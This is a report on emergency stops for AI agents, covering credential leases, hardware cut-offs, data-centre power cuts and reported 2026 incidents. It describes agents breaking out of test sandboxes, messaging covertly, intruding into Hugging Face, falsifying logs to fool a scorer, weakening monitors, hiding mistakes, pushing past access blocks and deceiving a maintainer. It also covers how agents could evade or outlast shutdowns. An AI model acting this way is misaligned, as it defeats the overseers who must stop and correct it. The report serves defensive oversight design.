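
Such precision is useful for routine changes. In an emergency, a company can cut off every branch, just as a scram shuts down the whole reactor, and restore the legitimate work later.

Accounts that the agent has created are harder to deal with. The agent that maintains a deployment pipeline, for example, may have set up a nightly backup account with its own password. Revoking the agent's token doesn't affect that password. A rule that new accounts can't have more permissions than the agent would limit what they can do, but not how long they last. The company needs a record of which agent created each account, kept where the agent can't edit it, and a way to disable all of an agent's accounts at once.

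*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends registering an agent's owner, tools and right to create sub-agents before issuing any credentials. It also separates suspension from deletion, so a company can disable an account without losing the record of what it did. The register must also cover changes agents make to themselves. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), most systems track how agents delegate authority, but a self-modifying agent may be replaced, copied or rolled back to an earlier version. If the register treats each version as a new agent, revoking one version's access may leave the others with theirs.

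### A lease works like a rod held up by current

A lease is a permission that expires unless an outside party keeps renewing it. That party can end the lease by no longer renewing it, without having to send a message that reaches every service, as they would to revoke an ordinary token.

An agent keeps its access only while its credentials are renewed, just as the control rods in a pressurised water reactor stay raised only while current holds them up. When the renewals stop, the access lapses, whether someone ordered a shutdown or the network failed. To keep running, both the agent and the reactor depend on something they can't supply themselves.

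The analogy has a limit, because a rod begins to fall almost at once, while a lease has to run out. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a simple formula for the most an agent can do in that time:

actions after the stop order ≤ actions per second × lifetime in seconds

The table compares a five-minute lease with a 12-hour token for an agent that takes two actions a second. It assumes that no revocation message gets through, that the agent renews each one just as it expires, and that the order to stop comes at a random time.

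| | 5-minute lease | 12-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Longest access after the order | 5 minutes | 12 hours |
| Average access after the order | 2.5 minutes | 6 hours |
| Most actions after the order | 600 | 86,400 |
| Average actions after the order | 300 | 43,200 |
| Renewals in 12 hours | 144 | 1 |

Compared with a 12-hour token, the five-minute lease cuts the agent's remaining time by a factor of 144, but it needs 144 times as many renewals. It also makes spurious trips more likely. If the renewal service fails for ten minutes, every agent on a five-minute lease loses access, while only about 1.4% of agents on 12-hour tokens would need a renewal in that time. A company could reduce this risk by running a second renewal service or by letting agents renew well before their leases expire.

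Deochake's design uses much shorter leases. A parent agent sends its sub-agents a signed signal, or heartbeat, at regular intervals, and a service accepts a sub-agent's credential only with a recent heartbeat. The longest a sub-agent can keep its access after the signals stop is

W + Δ + ε

where W is how old a heartbeat may be, Δ is the time between heartbeats, and ε allows for differences between clocks. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, Deochake puts the worst case at 40 seconds, compared with an hour for a typical token. The service needs only a stored key and a clock, so it can refuse a sub-agent even when it has lost contact with the rest of the network. In one test, 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy all lost access within the predicted time.

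The parent agent sends these heartbeats, so its sub-agents stop when it does, but the heartbeats can't stop the parent itself. To make the parent stoppable, its own access has to be a lease that expires unless an account it can't change renews it. An agent that runs its own renewal service is like a reactor control system with a second power cable to the rods that bypasses the trip breakers. The agent must also be unable to change the services that check the lease or the clocks those services use.

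An agent must not be able to use a short lease to get access that outlasts it. Suppose the agent can create a sub-agent with a new five-minute credential, and the sub-agent can do the same. If each creates the next just before its own credential expires, the chain could continue indefinitely after the company stops renewing the first lease. The issuer can prevent this by making every new credential expire no later than the one used to create it, and by accepting renewals only from outside the chain.

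A lease can also run out after a set number of uses. Parakhin simulated an agent that took 100 actions in each unit of time. A lease lasting 60 units allowed 6,000 actions after revocation, while a credential limited to 50 uses allowed 50, however fast the agent worked. The limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with 20 of them could take 1,000 actions. It also doesn't restrict how much harm each action does, and an agent can delete a database with a single action.

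Leases and revocation messages work best together, like the two coils on a reactor's trip breaker. A revocation message can act within seconds, but it needs a working connection, as the shunt coil does. A lease still ends access when the connection is lost, like the coil that holds the breaker closed only while it has power. The five-minute lease limits the damage in cases like Liu and colleagues' blocked link, provided the cached permissions expire with it.

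### Deleting the machines from outside

A company can also shut down or delete the machines the agent runs on, using a parent account that the agent can't change. This stops the model's loop and any commands running there, even if the agent has replaced its harness. It doesn't cancel credentials that the agent has copied elsewhere. It also isn't fail-safe, because it works only if an order reaches the cloud provider.

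A deleted machine may also come back, because cloud systems often replace missing machines automatically. An agent that maintains infrastructure may have written the replacement rules. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping an agent could trigger further activity, and recommends searching afterwards for any remaining processes, pending tasks and access.

The order of the steps therefore matters. For the pipeline agent, the parent account should first block the creation of new machines, accounts and credentials in production. It can then revoke existing credentials and stop renewing leases, and finally shut down the machines. If it deleted the machines first, an automatic rule or a sub-agent might restore them using credentials that still worked. Keeping copies of the disks would let investigators see what the agent had done.

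ServiceNow, Zenity and Covasant offer control systems that can revoke an agent's permissions when they detect a violation, according to TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Open Agent Safety Platform can quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox, and can do so from separate hardware. Neither source gives test results. TechTarget describes a kill switch both as an "integral part" of the agent's software design and as a separate control plane outside the harness, but only a separate control plane could be out of the agent's reach. A buyer needs to know which account the product runs in, who can change its settings, and whether the agent keeps its access if the product loses contact.

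The parent account has no power over machines and services that belong to someone else. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, addresses this problem. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in November 2026. The guide divides interventions into levels, from the hardware and physical infrastructure an AI system runs on to the software and communications it uses to act. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have technical control of the switch but may not have developed the AI system or own it.

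An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. On the network, an owner might block one address or cut the connections between many, and in a data centre, they might disconnect one chip or the whole building. If a person misuses a commercial model, Ji and colleagues suggest blocking the person's network address, restricting access to the model or blocking the harness. If an agent has escaped its containment without its operator noticing, several owners may have to act together, which would disrupt other users more.

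Restricting access to the model could be a useful addition to the parent account for the pipeline agent. If the agent uses a model on an AI developer's servers, the developer can refuse its requests, which leaves the harness with no model output to act on. The agent's rights in the company's cloud account give it no control over those servers. But it might switch to another developer's model if it can find or buy a credential for one, or to an open-weight model on a machine it controls. Programs it has already started can also keep running without a model.

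CSET's guide recommends that officials establish the source of an incident, the least disruptive intervention that would end it, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A company can answer some of these questions before it deploys an agent. It can list every outside service the agent may use, with an emergency contact and the longest time a credential for that service stays valid. If one cloud provider issues 12-hour tokens and answers emergency requests only in office hours, a five-minute lease in the company's own account won't stop the agent from using that provider overnight.

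## Do hardware and power cut-offs offer better separation?

Hardware and power cut-offs can be more separate than software stops, because an agent can't rewire a circuit or close a breaker that has to be reset by hand. They are no more separate when the hardware is controlled by software the agent can reach, as it often is in data centres. The most thorough design, Guillotine, is still a proposal, and so are most chips that would stop without a valid licence. Companies can cut power today, but this interrupts everyone else's work on the same equipment and stops only what runs at that site.

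### Guillotine

A hypervisor is a program that runs other software in isolated compartments and controls what each compartment can use. It normally shares processors and memory with that software, which may learn what the hypervisor is doing from traces left there, such as data in a common cache. A malicious model could use this information to escape, so *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes hardware that removes most of the sharing.

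A Guillotine machine has two kinds of processor core. Model cores run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores run only the supervising software. Each kind has its own memory, and no wires connect the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the model has no address it could use to read or change that memory, whatever permissions it gained. Other wires let a hypervisor core pause a model core, inspect and edit its memory, run it one instruction at a time or power it down. The hypervisor can also block new executable code, which is meant to prevent the model from rewriting itself.

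The model can't directly use a network card, a disk or a GPU, the type of chip that does most of a model's calculations. To use one, it writes a request in a small area of memory it shares with a hypervisor core, then signals that core, which checks the request and carries it out if acceptable. A limit on the number of signals keeps the model from overloading the hypervisor.

The shared memory makes Guillotine less separate than a reactor's protection system, where isolation amplifiers let nothing back in. Guillotine's hypervisor has to read what the model writes, so a bug in the code that reads it could give the model a way in. Mickens and colleagues therefore want a small hypervisor with a formal proof of correctness, as seL4 has. If the hypervisor fails one of its own checks, it reboots into offline isolation, the fourth of six levels:

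1. **Standard:** the model can use the channels the hypervisor has granted.
2. **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or records more of them.
3. **Severed:** the model has no channels, but its cores stay on so that investigators can examine them.
4. **Offline:** all the cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the power and network cables. People can reconnect them.
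5. **Decapitation:** the system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before a restart.
6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the infrastructure around them.

A misbehaviour detector in the hypervisor software can call for stricter isolation but not looser. Seven administrators share a separate control console, where three votes can tighten the isolation and five can relax it. A model that won over four administrators still couldn't get the isolation relaxed or prevent the other three from tightening it. If it won over five, it could get the isolation relaxed, and the remaining two would have too few votes to order a stop. The console and the hypervisor cores exchange heartbeat signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them.

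Mickens and colleagues suggest several kinds of detector without choosing one. They don't specify how the disconnecting switches get their power, so it is unclear whether the physical stage is fail-safe. Because a model might persuade a technician to install extra equipment, they want inspectors to look for additions as well as tampering. They expect the system to raise operating costs, and propose laws that would require it for the riskiest models and reduce the liability of companies that use it.

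Guillotine wouldn't prevent harm through a channel that the hypervisor allows. The agent that maintains a company's deployment pipeline, for example, needs a channel to the company's cloud account. The hypervisor would have to check each command the agent sent there, as a rules engine does, or cut the channel.

### Work on existing and simulated hardware

Mickens and colleagues presented Guillotine at a workshop and reported no prototype. Two projects from 2026 pursue similar aims with smaller changes to existing hardware.

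*Airlock* (2026) cites evidence that agents have escaped from containers and virtual machines, two common kinds of software compartment, by exploiting bugs and misconfigurations. It puts the supervisor in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects even from the operating system and hypervisor beneath it. As long as that protection holds, an agent that takes over the operating system still can't alter the supervisor's rules.

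Such an agent might still be able to stop the supervisor from running, because this kind of protection doesn't guarantee the supervisor any processor time on the host machine. Stopping the supervisor also stops the agent's actions if each one needs the supervisor's approval, but if the supervisor only monitors the agent, the agent can carry on unobserved.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose slowing a chip instead of stopping it. They argue that a full shutdown also interrupts harmless work on the chip and creates a single point of failure. Their controls sit in the chip's memory system, where no software can reach them. In a simulation of an NVIDIA A100, cutting one cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt reading by 80%. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly had a similar effect on answer writing.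 The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100.

Throttling gives people more time to investigate, but it doesn't put the system in a safe state. An agent that takes two actions a second would still take 24 a minute after being slowed by 80%. The signal that triggers the throttling also needs protection. Ma and colleagues suggest triggering it with either a detector on the chip, which would depend on advances in reading models' internal workings, or a cryptographically signed order from outside.

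### Chips that need a licence to run

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardware version of a lease in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A security module on each data-centre AI chip would block the chip unless it had an up-to-date operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce export controls, but such a licence could also limit how long an agent keeps its computing power.

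Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes one way to build this. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each control something the chip needs, such as part of its addition logic or its internal message routing. A block works as follows:

1. Its allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, the body that issues licences.
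3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of allowance, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline or in an unknown place. Instead, the chip has to stop when approval doesn't arrive. Someone trying to bypass the system would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Adding 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would add only 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of an NVIDIA H100.

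The redundancy has a cost, because a single block that fails in the stopped position could spoil the chip's calculations. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a year, about 1% of chips would fail this way annually. (These failure rates are illustrative.)

When renewals stop, the chip keeps working until it has used its allowance. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. An agent that takes two actions a second could take 518,400 in three days, but only 600 before a five-minute lease on its credentials expired. The allowance is also measured in operations rather than hours, so one meant to last three days would last 30 on a chip running at a tenth of its speed. A licence is therefore better as a backup than as an emergency stop. Other designs would slow the chip when the licence expires. *The Open-Weight Paradox*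 (2026) mentions both this option and a complete shut-off.

### Forged and withheld licences

Anyone who stole the authoriser's signing key could issue unlimited licences. An agent that maintained the servers holding the key could do the same, so those servers are part of the stop path. Someone could also stop chips in legitimate use by destroying the key, blocking licence renewals or ordering the authoriser to withhold them.

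*Resourced Authority* (2026) assumes that the key holder in any such system can be trusted. The holder could be a regulator, an escrow service or a group of representatives who sign together. A chip can enforce a budget and an expiry date, but people elsewhere have to judge whether an AI system has caused harm and should lose its licence.

Petrie recommends secure backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum of independent parties who must sign together. A quorum involves the same compromise as a reactor's voting rule. Suppose each of five signers has a 5% chance of having their key stolen and, separately, a 5% chance of being unavailable when a licence is due.

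| Signatures needed | Chance a thief can forge a licence | Chance nobody can renew a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | Under 1 in a million |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | Under 1 in a million | 23% |

These figures assume that the signers fail independently, which they may not if all five use the same brand of secure device.

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes hardware kill switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. It also notes that its GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

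Some of these objections don't apply to the licensing proposals. CNAS wants licences mainly on data-centre chips, and a buyer could know about the licence and agree to it, so it needn't be a secret backdoor. Petrie's chips have no remote "off" command for a hacker to send. But the main objection still stands, because an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable all the chips that depend on them. Quorums and backups make this less likely, but the chips would still need the keys.

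### Chips already in use

CNAS found that leading chips already had many of the necessary features but lacked enough protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add that protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says widespread deployment would take about four more years. Even if work had started when CNAS published its report in January 2024, licensed chips would not be widespread until sometime between mid-2029 and early 2032.

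Ansari rates 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. On-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations as Petrie's allowance does, still needs research and has no working prototype. The H100 has performance counters that engineers could adapt, but its firmware can access them, and they weren't designed to resist tampering.

Older chips will remain a gap as long as they work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that manufacturers can't add offline licensing to them unless they already have suitable firmware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* replies that the share of such chips will shrink as new ones replace them. Replacement helps with future systems, but an agent that can move its work might choose the older chips still in use.

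Tracking chips is closer to being put into practice than stopping them. In November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies a chip's location and identity. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, Dylan Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also require location checks. An industry group that includes NVIDIA called these checks "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster recalls NVIDIA staff telling him privately that they could do them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Location checks could help officials find the building where a chip is running, but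 they don't stop the chip.

### Cutting power or the network at a data centre

Engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries take over at once, and generators usually start within a minute. Opening the breaker on the grid connection would therefore only switch the building to its backup supplies. To stop the agent's machines, someone has to cut the power downstream of the point where the grid, batteries and generators join. Many servers draw power from two separate feeds, and both must be cut.

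Many computer rooms have an emergency button that disconnects everything, including the batteries. In a common design, the button works through a shunt coil, so the power stays on if the button's wiring fails. A fail-safe coil would cut the power instead, but then a loose wire could shut down the room, which few data-centre owners would want because they sell reliability.

Software also manages much of this equipment. Staff can switch individual outlets over the network, and most servers contain a small management computer that can turn the main machine on or off. An agent that maintains infrastructure may have credentials for both. It could turn a server back on after someone turned it off, so the physical switch would be no more separate from the agent than a software one.

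The remedy is a breaker that only a person at the panel can close. Remote staff could still be able to open it, but an agent might block their order, so the breaker also needs a button with its own wiring. No software should sit between the button and the breaker, as with the key switch on an industrial safety controller.

Cutting the network leaves the machines running, as Guillotine's severed level does, and preserves evidence in their memory. The agent can no longer act outside the building, but it can still change or delete whatever is inside. A data centre usually has several fibre connections, and some have a mobile link for emergency maintenance, so operators must cut all of them. The cut also blocks revocation orders from outside, so it works best with short leases that nothing inside the building can renew.

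The table compares these cut-offs with the ten properties of a separate shutdown system.

| Property | Guillotine | Licensed chips | Power cut at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures danger itself | Yes, by reading the model's memory | No, people decide | No, people decide |
| The agent can't change it | If the hypervisor has no exploitable bug | If the signing keys are out of reach | If the breaker controls are out of reach |
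| Removes something the agent needs and can't supply | Yes | Yes | Yes, if backups are cut too |
| Loss of power or signal leads to a stop | Yes, for lost heartbeats | Yes, after a delay | No, backups take over |
| Final step uses energy already in place | Not specified | Needs none | Usually, a spring opens the breaker |
| Survives any single failure | Not shown | Yes on the chip, and with a quorum for the keys | No, every feed must open |
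| Has a second, different method | Yes, electronic and physical stages | Possible, with several block designs | A network cut, for outside actions |
| People can test it in use | Yes, except the destructive levels | Yes, one chip at a time | Yes, one feed at a time |
| Only people can restart the system | Yes, with five votes | If people approve each renewal | If the breaker needs a manual reset |
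| The agent can't outrun it | It can check requests first | No | No |

Combining a power cut with Petrie's security blocks removes some of these weaknesses. A power cut alone may not last, because an agent elsewhere or an automatic rule could restore the supply. But the security blocks start with an allowance of zero, so a chip that regained power would do no work until the authoriser issued a new licence.

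### Other users and other sites

Unlike a reactor, a server doesn't overheat after losing power, but the outage harms the people using it. If an agent occupies eight of a building's 10,000 chips, cutting the building's power also stops the other 9,992, which might be running a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Operators may hesitate to cut the power because of that damage.

A company can avoid much of this by setting aside racks for a powerful agent, with their own breakers and network switch. Cutting their power or network connection then affects little else. This costs more than renting shared machines, and it works only while the agent cannot move to other machines.

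Large systems also run on many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios says in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Cloud companies often run a service at several sites so that one can take over when another fails. If each site's cut-off works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is about 3% for three sites and 10% for ten. One surviving site may be enough to restart the agent everywhere, whereas a reactor can shut down even with its strongest control rod stuck.

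In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND assesses three measures that the United States might take, alone and at short notice, against an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. He leaves out local steps such as cutting power to data centres, because they lack global reach.

One measure is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. A single detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and many data centres may have similar protection. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

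Shutting down the internet would be difficult too. Vermeer considers disabling the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, as stored copies expired, but a capable AI system could use the numbers directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, some 600 undersea cables, satellites and private networks. Any of these steps would contain the AI system without removing it, and would cut people off from the network they needed to coordinate their response.

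Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue system needs or to find and delete it. He considers this more likely to work but highly speculative, and the released programs might also escape control. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing a joint response in advance. He thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if governments can identify specific targets.

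## What should trip the switch, and can it act in time?

A shutdown starts with a signal that something is wrong. Reactors trip on physical quantities such as neutron flux, pressure and temperature. No measure works as well for AI agents, because whether an action is harmful usually depends on its purpose and on who permitted it. Operators have to combine several weaker signals, and in 2026 people often took days or weeks to notice the danger or take it seriously.

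### Why an agent has no neutron count

Neutron flux measures how many neutrons pass through the core each second. It rises and falls with the fission power that heats the fuel. Engineers can calculate how high the flux can go before the fuel is damaged, and set the trip limit below that. The limit applies whatever caused the rise, and the core can't falsify the reading.

An agent's actions have no such scale. An agent that maintains a deployment pipeline may delete dozens of old machines in a normal week. Deleting the machine that holds the customer database takes the same command with a different machine name.

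An agent can also do harm with a few inexpensive actions. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, discusses an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. A limit on spending or speed would probably have missed this, and the assistant was working within the booking system, as its task required.

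Some conditions are still easy to check. *Safe AI Evaluation* points out that a network filter can block the public internet without understanding what an agent is planning. Similarly, a program can check whether a process is still running without being able to do that process's work. Fixed checks like these suit boundaries that an agent should never cross, but they can't cover harm that nobody thought to rule out.

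### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned some safeguards off because the test measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored their work.

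OpenAI's August technical report shows that staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.

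On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server that supplied their software. Responders then discovered that somebody had gained administrator access to the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, but the leaders handling the incident didn't know how significant the board was. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and within about a day the agents had internet access and a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) distinguishes the signs OpenAI missed from those it failed to act on.

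The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. The AI models that Hugging Face used to sort its security alerts linked the separate signals into one attack. But the system rated the alert too low to page the on-call team, according to the company's account, quoted in *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026). Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of their runs had already ended at about the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, so the attack was weakening by then.

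Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its own research computers. OpenAI connected those agents to the earlier intrusion on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

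### Five signals compared

| Signal | Evidence from 2026 | What it can miss | What can set it off falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | A Claude model that couldn't pay found a free route | Harm that costs nothing | A large legitimate job |
| Rate of actions | An overload exposed the agents in OpenAI's server | Slow attacks and single harmful actions | Busy legitimate work |
| Forbidden destinations | Agents reached the internet three days before the intrusion | Harm through permitted services | An out-of-date list |
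| Monitoring models | OpenAI estimates over a day's warning | Unfamiliar attacks and unmonitored runs | Unusual but harmless work |
| Human alarm | A software maintainer refused an agent's harmful code | Anything people don't see or understand | A misunderstanding or a false report |

Spending is easy to measure outside the agent's reach because someone else issues the bill, but it is a poor guide to harm. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in one of four incidents Anthropic investigated, a Claude model tried to buy a phone number, couldn't pay, and found a free alternative. It then published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Legitimate work, on the other hand, can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days to analyse the July transcripts.

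The speed of an agent's actions has similar weaknesses as a trigger. The July attack was busiest on 11 July, with 7,677 reconstructed actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That averages about five a minute for the whole group, which might not stand out on a large platform. SANS, a security training organisation, says the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. To catch them, an alarm would have had to add up related events over hours.

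Limiting how long an agent can work without progress might give earlier warning. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to explore its surroundings and join the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. Stopping agents at such a limit would resemble tripping a reactor when its turbine shuts down, before the heat builds up. It would also stop some agents that were about to solve a difficult task.

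Of the five, a forbidden destination is the closest to a reactor's fixed limit. The July agents first regained access to the public internet early on 8 July, more than three days before they got into Hugging Face. A rule that stopped the run on any such contact could have prevented the intrusion. The sensor would have had to be at the network's outer edge, because the agents went through a server that was itself allowed online.

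This signal needs a clear boundary. In its late July tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access, so outside contact alone did not indicate a fault. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that 10 of the 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions, 19 in all. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the agents ran for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations in October 2026. With the connection closed, any outside contact is a fault, and a simple filter can act on it.

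A single website can also contain both areas an agent may enter and areas it may not. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and entered areas that weren't public. According to the AI Incident Database, it read files and wrote others to an internal server, though officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI did not notify the government until September, Information Age reported in November 2026. The portal was a reasonable place for the agent to look, so a list of forbidden destinations might not have included it. A count of refused requests could have shown that the agent kept trying after the site blocked it.

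Decoys make a boundary easier to monitor. A decoy is a fake password, account or machine that no legitimate task requires, so its use is strong evidence of trouble. SANS says agents can't easily tell decoys from real systems, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research network. But a decoy works only if an agent happens to use it.

### What monitoring models and people notice

Unlike a fixed limit, a monitoring model can take context into account. For example, it might classify deleting an old machine as routine but not deleting the database. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion. The monitors weren't running on these evaluations at the time, and OpenAI made the estimate afterwards,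 when it knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, ten times each. It caught eight of them every time and never caught 20, Axios reports. If each trial had independently had an even chance of catching an attack, the chance of missing the same one ten times would have been

0.5^10 ≈ 1 in 1,000

and probably none of the 40 would have escaped completely. The failures clearly had common causes, so running the same monitor again gives little extra protection.

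A monitor can also be misled by the records it reads. A reactor's protection system measures danger directly, but a model's written reasoning is the model's own account of what it is doing. The July agents wrote openly about their plans, but they also experimented with falsifying the record of their actions to fool the automated scorer. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors ultimately read, while METR found false outputs in the transcripts it received. Either way, a monitor is safer if it also has network or cloud records from outside the agent's machine.

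An agent may interfere with the monitor too. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. A monitor can also miss bad behavior simply because it checks only some of what a model does. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote instructions to conceal mistakes, and that a monitor covering 20% of samples caught this six weeks later.

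People sometimes notice what automatic signals miss. In one of the UK tests, an agent invented identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused. Anthropic staff noticed that a group of research agents had quietly stopped doing part of their work. This took them three days because the usual measurements looked normal. Both cases are in Lemieux and Abouzeid's review.

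But people can also see a danger and fail to act. *The Law of Stop* describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. An escalator is a much easier case than an AI agent, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the button.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

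The delay before a stop has three parts: detecting the danger, deciding what to do and carrying out the order. If an agent acts at a steady rate,

actions before the stop = action rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time)

As an illustration, if an agent takes one action per second and the three times add up to 30 minutes, it takes 1,800 actions before it stops. At that rate, 700 agents would take 1.26 million. At the average rate on the busiest day of the July attack, however, the whole group would have taken about 160 recorded actions in half an hour.

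The number of agents may also grow during the delay. More than 50 found the July message board within a few hours of its first message. If n agents each take r actions per second, and their number doubles every D seconds, the total after t seconds is

r × n × D/ln 2 × (2^(t/D) − 1)

If a group of agents starts with one member and doubles every ten minutes, and each agent acts once per second, the group takes about 6,060 actions in half an hour. That is over three times the 1,800 a single agent would take. Each further ten minutes roughly doubles the total. A cap on the number of sub-agents prevents this, much as a slow motor limits how fast a control rod can come out.

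OpenAI's timeline shows how long each stage took in July, counting from the agents' return to the internet.

| Stage | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 July: agents regain internet access | 19 July: security alert | 11 days |
| Decision | 19 July: security alert | 20 July: OpenAI blocks the evaluation entirely | About a day |
| Execution | 20 July: OpenAI blocks the evaluation entirely | 29 July: last known copy of the model family shut down | 9 days |

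The danger was smaller than nine days suggests, because OpenAI reported that most of the model family had been shut down by 23 July, and the last copy handled little traffic. Still, even with better detection, there would have been a long delay. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by task, agent or type of work, so responders don't have to find each run separately.

Even a one-second delay may be too long if a single command can delete a database. The only safeguard is to check such actions before they happen, as an outside authorisation program does. A trip is better suited to harm that builds up over many actions.

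### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July intrusion, OpenAI connected its monitors to a system that alerts staff, aiming to notify them within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all trial-and-error training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its Astra models, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

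On 27 June, the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the rule, uncertainty is now a reason to pause. That doesn't guarantee a different result, because the June responders had correctly explained the alert as part of a hacking test. A responder who considers strange behaviour normal for such a test might still call the alert a false alarm.

If the notification and the staff's response each took the full 30 minutes, an agent acting once per second could take 3,600 actions in that hour. An hour would probably have been quick enough in July, when the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A faster attack might be over in less than an hour.

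The rule isn't fail-safe while it depends on people, because the agents keep running if nobody answers the page. In its August report, OpenAI said it was working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically when staff don't respond within a short time. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### Automatic or human?

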